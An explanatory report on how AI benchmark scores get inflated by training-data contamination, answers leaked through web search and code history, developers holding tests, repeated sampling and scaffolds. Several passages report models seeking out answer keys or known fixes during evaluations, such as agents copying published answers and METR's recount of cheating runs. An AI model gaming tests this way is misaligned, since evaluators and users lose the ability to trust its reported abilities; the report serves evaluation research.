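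In both cases, skill alone is not enough, because the description omits the requirement. A model trained on the original fix can supply the function name or repair the two extra problems. Most of these missing details are short, so the model doesn't need to have memorized the whole fix.

Exposure to test material can raise a score considerably. Suppose two equally skilled models each pass 90% of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI reported no flaw and fail the 82 flawed ones, so that both score about 75%. If one of them has also learned the hidden details behind half of the flawed tasks, it passes another 41 and scores about 83%. In the six months before the audit, the best published score rose by only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. As models improve, the tasks they still fail are increasingly the flawed ones, so exposure accounts for more of the remaining differences between their scores.

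OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that Scale AI had built in a similar way. The same probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model produced a complete gold patch. But Pro's grading had the same weakness. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigating agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task, working in parallel, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the recommendation.

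Some of these flaws make tasks easier. The agents judged that overly lenient tests, which let incomplete work pass, were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put this at 9.4%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable as written, some because the tests required the maintainers' own class names. This is close to OpenAI's figure once the overly lenient tests are left out.

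### An experiment with unguessable answers

An audit can show that a model has seen a task, but not whether it would have failed the task otherwise. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) answers that question for an artificial test of 2,048 problems. Each is a small database query or Python program with one value missing, and the model must choose among four candidates. A private registry determines the correct value, and nothing in the problem reveals it, so an unexposed model scores about 25% by chance. Singh ran every program with all four candidates and kept only problems where exactly one value gave the right output on every test input.

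Singh then fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on the registry entries for half of the problems and the other on the entries for the rest. Each entry appeared 32 times in each of two formats. For every problem, therefore, only one copy had been trained on the answer. Comparing the two copies on the same problem rules out the possibility that the exposed problems were easier, which is the main weakness of comparisons made after the fact.

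In Singh's experiments, exposure to test material raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points for two models (Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B), each in two programming languages. Rewording the problems left the gains almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh renamed the database tables or data fields throughout, the gains were 2.8 to 5.6 points. Changing a test's wording or names therefore won't necessarily remove the benefit of exposure. Schaeffer and colleagues did see the benefit collapse, but their models had memorised long solutions as strings, whereas Singh's needed only to connect a problem's key with one short value.

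These figures can't be subtracted from a real score to correct for contamination. Singh ran the models with the effect of the extra training scaled down to between 28% and 44%, and a higher setting might have produced larger gains. In an ordinary test, however, a capable model can work out many of the answers itself, and exposure adds nothing on those questions. The experiment most closely resembles a coding task whose tests require a function name that the task doesn't state.

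### Equivalent questions in different words

Most exposure in a large training corpus is less direct. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They call exposure to these duplicates soft contamination. To find duplicates, they converted all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its pretraining text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They then searched for the closest matches to each test item and had a language model judge samples of those matches. At least 76% of the CodeForces problems and every MBPP problem had a semantic duplicate.

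Some of this overlap is hard to avoid. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a list of lists, and any large collection of code will contain such a function.

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a test's items and scoring it on both halves. The tests were ZebraLogic, MBPP and MuSR (reasoning puzzles in story form). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions that Olmo 3 learned from.

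| Test | Accuracy before | Exact copies: exposed half | Exact copies: other half | Semantic duplicates: exposed half | Semantic duplicates: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

(The semantic duplicates are regenerated stories for MuSR, paraphrases for ZebraLogic and equivalent Python exercises for MBPP.)

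Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on MuSR puzzles whose duplicates it had not been trained on. Memorized answers can't explain that gain, so the model must have learned something the puzzles share. On ZebraLogic, training on paraphrases barely raised the score, and training on more heavily changed versions lowered it. The model had already been trained on about half of the ZebraLogic questions. Training on items that were similar only in topic produced no substantial gain on any of the three tests.

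Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the gains are shallow, extending to the rest of the same test but not to related tests. The evidence is mixed. After the MuSR training, the model's score on another set of detective puzzles stayed flat at about 28%, but random guessing would give about 24%, so the second test may have been too hard to show an improvement. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, the score on a different programming test, HumanEval, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like an ordinary improvement in programming.

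The researchers also tested a more realistic amount of contamination. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given test item. They took 10,000 clean examples, replaced 500 of them with duplicates of MuSR puzzles (four for each of 125), and trained three models on the result. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR that had not been duplicated than models trained only on clean examples. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

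The amount of exposure to each puzzle is realistic for MBPP, but MuSR had no natural duplicates in the data searched. The total exposure is also large, since one example in twenty was a MuSR puzzle. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of practising one type of puzzle over not practising it at all, which a developer could get without having seen the test.

### Practice on the same kind of task

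Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to measure how much of the progress between generations of models came from such practice. They divided 56 pretrained models, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding such practice to pretraining. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

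The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same exercises, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more from this training, so the newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on each test, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only older models and trained some of them on the task. Those models then led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the lead of the newer generation. The lead disappeared when all the models received the same training.

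To check whether the newer models might still have memorised the questions, the researchers used two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. These are normally scored by how likely the model rates each possible answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with lettered options. Memorisation can't easily explain this, because the content was unchanged. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

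The comparison holds training compute constant, so it excludes gains from training on more data with more compute. It also covers open models from before 2025, most of which had not learned to reason at length. It therefore doesn't measure what share of a current closed model's gains comes from practice, but it shows that practice alone can produce a lead as large as the one between two generations of models.

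### Fresh copies of old tests

The most direct check for memorised questions is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models, and matched them to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers.

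They also checked in three other ways whether the new problems matched GSM8K's. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes solved about four problems from either set. Two language models released before GSM8K, which therefore couldn't have trained on it, scored about the same on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new problems than on the old ones, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at nearly every size. Leading models of the time, including the Claude, Gemini and GPT models, lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the companies behind the leading models may have filtered their data better, or that the models may have been strong enough to solve the new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They favour the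 second explanation, because Mistral Large showed no loss while the smaller Mistral models did, and a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one of its models. Even the models that lost most had real ability, as Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

The GSM1k results are reassuring about the leading models of 2024 on easy problems. Newer comparisons for coding agents show larger drops but have weaker controls. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that its makers wrote from scratch and, according to Epoch AI, never submitted to the projects concerned. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the tests to match. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both benchmarks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on DeepSWE to 62.5% on MaxxBench, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

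Drops of 13 and 16 points would be serious if exposure caused all of them, but a changed requirement can also make a task harder. Qin and colleagues report no test of human solvers or of a model that couldn't have seen DeepSWE, so nobody can say how much of the drops comes from familiarity. The drops are better read as an upper limit on the effect of familiarity than as an estimate of it.

### Levels, growth and rankings

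Exposure to test questions can raise a score only by turning failures into successes, so the gain is at most the share of questions the model has seen multiplied by its failure rate on those questions without exposure. A model that would pass 90% of a test without exposure can gain at most 10 percentage points, even if it has seen every question. This limit helps explain why leading models lost so little on GSM1k, and it means that scores on hard tests can be inflated more than scores on easy ones.

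The same limit applies to the most dramatic recent figures. Qin and colleagues let four open pretrained models keep writing after answering a test question, and checked whether the models reproduced other questions from the test with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. It even repeated a spelling mistake. When Qin and colleagues marked every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, taking it from first among the four models to last. Two of the others lost less than 2 points.

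This is very strong evidence of exposure, but the adjusted score assumes that ERNIE would have failed every question it had memorised, and the published figures suggest it wouldn't have. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.2% before the adjustment and 17.2% after it. The questions it didn't reproduce make up 19.9% of the test, so it solved about 86% of them (17.2 out of 19.9), compared with about 92% of the questions it did reproduce. The same calculation for OpenBookQA gives about 97% and 99%. ERNIE may also have trained on the remaining questions without reproducing them, in which case these gaps understate the effect of training on test material. Even so, that training could have raised its average by far less than 16.6 points.

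Exposure also can't account for most of the growth in scores on SWE-bench Pro, where the best result rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, they contributed at most 30 of those 57 points, even if the best system at the start passed none of them and the latest passed all, so at least 27 points came from sound tasks. Exposure may have helped with some of the sound tasks too, but OpenAI's probing found little exposure on this benchmark. Better models and scaffolds are the more likely cause.

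It is less clear how much training on test material raises the top scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a score of 93.9%, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed were impossible without inside information, no model lacking that information could score above 83.6%. Mythos Preview must have passed at least 51 of them. It may have memorized the hidden details, inferred them from the style of each project, or learned them from later versions of the software, as GPT-5.2 did with Django. Some of the tasks may also have been easier to solve without those details than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

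Anthropic denies that contamination explains the improvement. According to *SWE-bench*, a page of notes on its system card, a Claude model compared every solution with the gold patch and estimated the probability that it came from memory. The Claude model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks from the scores of all the models it was comparing. This is a reasonable way to find copied solutions, but it is less likely to catch a model that has memorized only the name of a function and writes the rest itself, which is enough to pass many of the flawed tests.

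Training on test material affects rankings only when some models gain more than others. Xiao and Cheng's paraphrasing test suggests that most of the public models they compared had memorised to a similar degree. But exposure can be very uneven, as when ERNIE's output contained 80% of GSM8K and that of each of the other three models contained under 6%. Models also differ in how much they have been trained on practice exercises. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, some model families lost their apparent superiority once all the models had been trained on the same exercises.

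Effects of this size usually won't erase large gaps between models. But the strongest closed models are often only a few points apart on public tests, and LeakScale measured a gain of a few points from a single short fact per question, so exposure alone could decide their order.

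## How answer keys leak through web search, test files and developers

A model that never trained on a test can still find the answers while taking it, either on the web or in the files testers give it. The model's developer may also have the test, because it paid for the test or because testers send the questions to its servers.

### Answers on the web

Many public benchmarks are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured how often search agents find them there. They tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions by experts in many fields), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and the science test GPQA. They recorded every page the agents retrieved. If a page had a Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name, they flagged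 the question.

The agents reached such a page on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.9–4.2% in GPQA and about 1% in SimpleQA. On Humanity's Last Exam, the strongest agent was over 20 percentage points more accurate on flagged questions than on the rest. In some logs, an agent discarded its own calculated answer and gave the published one instead.

Han and colleagues reran the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, because those questions might have been easier than the rest. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the overall Humanity's Last Exam score is about half a point, since only 3.4% of the questions were affected.

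Blocking one site doesn't remove every copy of an answer. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Later pages had apparently helped, though neither test should require knowledge from after its release. The comparison is rough because the date filter relies on information that many pages lack. The result also may not extend to other companies' products. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page when Han and colleagues tested them, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

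The publishers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict who can download them from Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some had also removed the canary string, a unique marker that helps developers find test material and exclude it from training data.

A retrieved page's address is weak evidence that an agent saw the answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between search results that only point to a benchmark's site, pages that contain the question or its source text, and pages that contain the question with its answer. The researchers ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could inspect, on six medical benchmarks and had a language model judge whether the retrieved text revealed the answer.

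Search results that pointed to a benchmark's site did not reliably help the agent. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, it was right 88.0% of the time when such results appeared and 92.8% when they didn't. Retrieving the answer itself helped on MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those right, compared with about 84% where its searches led to a benchmark's site but not to the question or answer. If it would also have got about 84% of the leaked questions right without the leak, the leak added about 2.5 points to its overall score of 87.3%.

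Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated the agent's score most on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, by 4%. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no benchmark site appeared (20.8%). But the agent retrieved the answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copying those answers can explain at most 2 points. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty. The same comparison on MedQA would imply that leaks had lowered the agent's score.

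Even frequent leaks may add little to a model's score if it can already answer the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. Wang and colleagues had to identify these leaks from the list of pages it visited, because commercial agents don't show their full search records.

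Correcting for leaked answers changed a leading closed model's score even less. Anthropic's correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that require long web searches, from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions.

### Memory that passes for search skill

Memory distorts BrowseComp scores much more than these leaks do. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) switched off all tools and gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. With search tools, they scored 73.0% and 69.8%. On a leaderboard they would look like similarly skilled search agents, although search added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 to DeepSeek's.

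The models may be able to do this without having trained on BrowseComp, because they could have learned the facts behind the questions from other training data. Even then, the score is a poor measure of how well the system finds information it hasn't already learned.

Testers can't easily separate memory from search on the live web, because they don't control which pages an agent will find. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents, each labelled by whether it supports the answer to a question. A tester can run the model without tools to measure what it remembers, and with the full collection to measure memory and search together. The tester can also remove the supporting documents, so that the agent can still search but can't find the evidence.

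Six models averaged 26.1% without tools but only 6.2% when they could search a collection with the evidence removed. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, although the knowledge behind its correct answers was still in its weights. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents often guess an answer from memory and search for confirmation, then abandon the guess when they find none. In every model studied, more than half of the search queries came from the model's own ideas rather than from anything it had retrieved, which supports this explanation.

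The run without tools is a better measure of memory than the drop. The drop doesn't show that memory accounts for nearly all of the agents' success, because some of the remaining documents were chosen for resembling evidence without supporting the answer, and these could mislead an agent. An agent that gives up an unsupported guess may even be acting sensibly.

Benchmarks can also limit how much memory helps by asking about recent events. The LiveBrowseComp benchmark contains 335 questions that each depend on a little-known fact from the 90 days before its construction. No model answered more than 2% of them correctly without tools. With tools, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. People using web search solved 30% of a sample of BrowseComp questions and 31% of a LiveBrowseComp sample, so the new questions don't seem harder to research.

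DeepSeek v3.2's score fell by 14 points, but the model moved from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on the new benchmark. Seed 2.0, a closed model from ByteDance, dropped by 36 points and remained near the top. Closed models took the first four places, with scores about 3 points apart.

Even when questions are new, evaluators still need to test models on them without tools. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) automatically generates its 800 questions from recent knowledge, yet models without tools scored as high as nearly 11%. The models may have guessed some answers or inferred them from older facts.

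### Answers in the test files

Coding benchmarks built from past bugs can also leak answers through a project's version history, which records every change to its code. If the testers copy the full history, the agent can read the later fix without going online.

SWE-bench had this fault. Its maintainers had written code to hide the later history, but some of it remained visible. They patched the benchmark and said the problem had gone unnoticed partly because only recent models seemed to exploit it.

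The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found few cases of models using leaked answers when it searched its old test records. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes in the code history, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. OpenAI's o3 twice succeeded after finding newer code online. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found three successes by GPT-5 and one by o3 that relied on answers or walkthroughs from the web. NIST puts successes of this kind at 0.1% of the logs on SWE-bench Verified and 0.3% on Cybench. Both figures are lower bounds, because the tool that searched the logs could miss cases. CAISI also found that it had left the answer to one Cybench challenge in a configuration file that agents could open.

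CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and use certain approved sites, because people doing this work also consult references. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the documentation for SWE-bench Verified gave no clear rule on internet access, so CAISI learned only from other evaluators' published logs that they were already running the benchmark offline. Until then, its scores and theirs had come from tests run under different conditions.

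Newer models use such leaks much more. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests by Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent. An automatic auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without seeing which had passed. It classified the model as having found the fix on the web in 57% of attempts and in the project's history in 9%. Of the model's successful attempts, 63% had retrieved a known fix.

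Cursor then removed the history and blocked web access except to approved sources of software packages. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test covering several programming languages, were as follows.

| Model and effort setting | History and web open | History removed, web restricted | Difference in points |
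|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

Without access restrictions, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by about 15 points. The restrictions reduce that lead to 6 points, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions came from access that would not be available for a new bug. The ranking also changes, with Composer 2.5 falling from level with GPT-5.4 to almost 4 points behind it.

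Copied answers raised the score by much less than their share of successes suggests. If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro used a retrieved fix, those successes made up about 55 of its 87 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when Cursor restricted access. The model could therefore still pass roughly three-quarters of those tasks, either by solving them or by remembering the fix from training.

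Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. But it reported that its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the study more credible. The study's test files predated SWE-bench's repair, so the figures don't apply to the repaired version. Blocking the web may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation, and Jain notes that how often the model tried to retrieve answers depended on its instructions.

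In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division (2026) found a smaller effect from the history alone: later changes left in SWE-bench Pro's public test files raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%. They also tried to reproduce 66 scores that developers had published on four coding benchmarks. Five were above the range they considered consistent with their own results, including four on SWE-bench Pro. The leak may have raised these scores, but the developers may also have used better scaffolds.

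A leak helps only a model that can use it. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that its open coding agent scored slightly lower when it could use the version history. The agent tried to find the fixes there but was bad at it, and wasted effort it could have spent on the bug. This fits Cursor's finding that some of the newest models gained most, and means that a leak can widen the gap between strong and weak models.

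Testers have to block both web access and the project's version history, because the same fix is usually available through both. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point after observing an agent that looked for the original fix before changing any code. The paper's standard setup therefore replaces that history with a single entry containing only the faulty version.

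### Correcting for answers that models sought out

Models have sometimes looked for answer keys or the scoring program without being told to. Evaluators must then decide how to count the resulting successes, and that choice can change the result far more than the leaks in BrowseComp did.

The clearest case is METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, which such a recount cut from about 13 hours to about 6. The estimate is a time horizon, meaning the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates task length to the chance of success. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR finalises the scores.

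The correction was so large partly because the horizon is the 50% point on a fitted curve, not a percentage of tasks passed. A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so the curve's position depends heavily on the long ones. Reclassifying a few successes on long tasks as failures can move the horizon by hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

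This decision greatly affected the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, but the uncertainty range ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

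Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is reasonable for a comparison, since the model didn't do the task. But it may underestimate what the model could do, because the model might have succeeded without cheating. METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

### Developers who hold the test

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to measure advanced reasoning. OpenAI funded it and owns the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and could see the questions and answers for all but 50 held-out problems, for which it would receive only the questions.

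Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because its contract barred it from disclosing the partnership without OpenAI's permission. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3 and then made the partnership public, but didn't explain who owned the problems or had access to them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI later admitted it should have been more open with them.

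None of this proves that OpenAI used the problems to raise its score. In a LessWrong discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI has also denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its results accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for them until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

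A developer that promises not to train on a test can still use it in other ways, such as releasing whichever version of a model scores highest on it, or adding training exercises in the branches of mathematics where the model fails. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either with FrontierMath, but outsiders couldn't have detected it from the score.

The held-out problems provide only a weak check. Suppose that a model with no unfair advantage would be expected to solve a quarter of the problems its developer can fully see and a quarter of the held-out ones. With 250 problems in the first group and 50 in the second, the difference between its two scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 percentage points from chance alone, so a gap of less than about 13 points would be weak evidence of special preparation. The check would also miss an advantage that extends to both groups, such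 as practice on similar problems. OpenAI can read the held-out questions too, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

Access to a benchmark's problems matters most when companies compete on it. Epoch AI may test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI is therefore the only competitor that can study most of the test.

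A company can also get test questions without paying for them, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to the company's servers, where the company may be able to store them. For *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's early period, Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 papers and compared the researchers' methods with OpenAI's policy on using customers' data. They estimated that researchers had exposed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks in a year. The estimate covers what OpenAI could have used, and doesn't show that OpenAI trained on all of it or that any score rose as a result.

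Questions alone are less useful to a developer than a full answer key, but they still reveal the test's format and difficulty, and experts or a stronger model can work out many of the answers. Some testers also send answers when they include solved examples in the prompt or ask a closed model to mark responses against the key.

Keeping a test off the web therefore doesn't keep it from the companies whose models are tested on it. A tester can ask for zero data retention, meaning the company running the model agrees not to store what it receives. METR requires this of any company it chooses to run an open model on its private tasks. A tester who doesn't trust any such company can run an open model on its own computers, but testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the company that runs it and relying on that company's promise to delete them.

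## How much of a score comes from the software around the model

Even on a test with no leaked answers, the same model can get very different scores, because its scaffold controls what it sees, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. Some researchers have raised a model's score by more than 30 percentage points by changing only the scaffold. Others have swapped one popular coding scaffold for another and found that the score changed little more than it did between two runs of the same scaffold. Much of this disagreement comes from which scaffolds were compared. A model can gain a lot from a scaffold that supplies something it lacked, but it usually gains much less from a switch between two well-built scaffolds.

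### What each part of a scaffold adds

Tools help most with work that language models do unreliably, such as long exact calculations. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) measured this with problems that a program generates afresh for each test, from basic arithmetic to hard constraint puzzles. Each type of problem has more than 10¹⁵ possible versions, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers. Removing the tools lowered overall accuracy by about 17% for GPT-5, 16% for GPT-5-mini and 44% for GPT-5-nano. The smallest model lost the most, probably because a correct program gives the right result whichever model wrote it.

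Context management matters when a long task fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one scaffold, one with better context management, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Lewis limited the window to 20,480 tokens and each attempt to eight minutes. Under these limits, the version with better context management solved 72 tasks, and the other solved 43. With a wide window, the two versions scored about the same on this benchmark.

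Retries and checks keep one mistake from ruining an attempt. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest scaffold kept the whole history and did nothing about failed tool calls. The second condensed the history, shortened the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The fullest also made the model check each step, and it returned to an earlier state when the model got stuck in a loop. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5% in the simplest scaffold and 65.5% in the fullest, while GPT-5.4 rose from 55.0% to 63.5% and Kimi K2.6 from 52.0% to 60.5%. Judging by the logs, the second scaffold's changes mostly prevented malformed commands and repeated searching. The checks in the fullest scaffold caught patches that fixed the reported bug but broke something else.

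The token budget limits how long an agent can keep working. OpenAI notes that extra computing helps most where success is easy to verify, as in many hacking tasks. An agent that can tell whether it has broken in can keep trying other routes, which may be why the UK AI Security Institute saw gains of up to 59% from a budget ten times larger. But more computing doesn't always help. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy than lower effort in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

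### Repeated attempts

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each of eight independent tries, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, their combined chance of success is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

Real systems gain less, partly because their attempts aren't independent. A model may score 30% because it always solves the same three tasks in ten and never solves the others, in which case retrying doesn't help. Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also one in five wrong answers, and the system submits the first answer that passes. Each try then has a 30% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 14% chance (0.7 × 0.2) of producing a wrong one that passes. Over eight tries, the system's success rate is about 68% instead of 94%.

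A system without a checker can take a majority vote among its own answers. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time wins a vote of five if at least three answers are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

Five votes raise a 60% chance of a correct answer to 68%, and 65 votes would raise it to about 95%. Voting strengthens the model's existing tendency, right or wrong, so five votes would lower a 40% chance to 32%. When a question has many possible answers, the wrong votes tend to be split among them, and the right answer can win with far less than half the votes.

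AI companies have published scores from repeated sampling beside rivals' single-attempt scores. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it gave the model 90.0% on the knowledge test MMLU, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini's figure came from 32 samples per question. The system took the majority answer if enough samples agreed, and otherwise used the model's single most likely response. GPT-4 had answered each question once, after seeing five solved examples. Google's technical report also gave the scores for equal methods:

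| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer after five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 samples | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 scored higher when each model gave one answer, while Gemini Ultra scored higher when each used 32 samples. Google had stated its method, but its headline comparison used the extra samples only for Gemini Ultra.

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a similar chart for Grok 3 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. The bars for Grok 3's reasoning models had a lighter upper section showing the score for the most common answer in 64 attempts. xAI labelled the method, but the bar for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort showed only its single-attempt score, which was higher than the Grok 3 models' single-attempt scores. OpenAI had shaded its charts for o1 in the same way in 2024, but those charts compared only its own models.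 Taking the most common answer works well on AIME because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and wrong attempts rarely agree.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Scores differ most when researchers compare a simple or general-purpose scaffold with a more elaborate or specialised one. Examples come from Zhang and colleagues, from a survey of agent design (*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, 2026), and from Starace's study of general assistants (*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, 2026).

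| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (Scale AI's standard scaffold) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (generalist scaffold) | 68% (SWE-Agent) | 34 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (generalist scaffold) | 46% (SWE-Agent) | 34 | Zhang and colleagues |
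| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.7% (developer's scaffold) | 10.9 | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 74.2% (mini-SWE-agent) | 76.2% (developer's scaffold) | 2.0 | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
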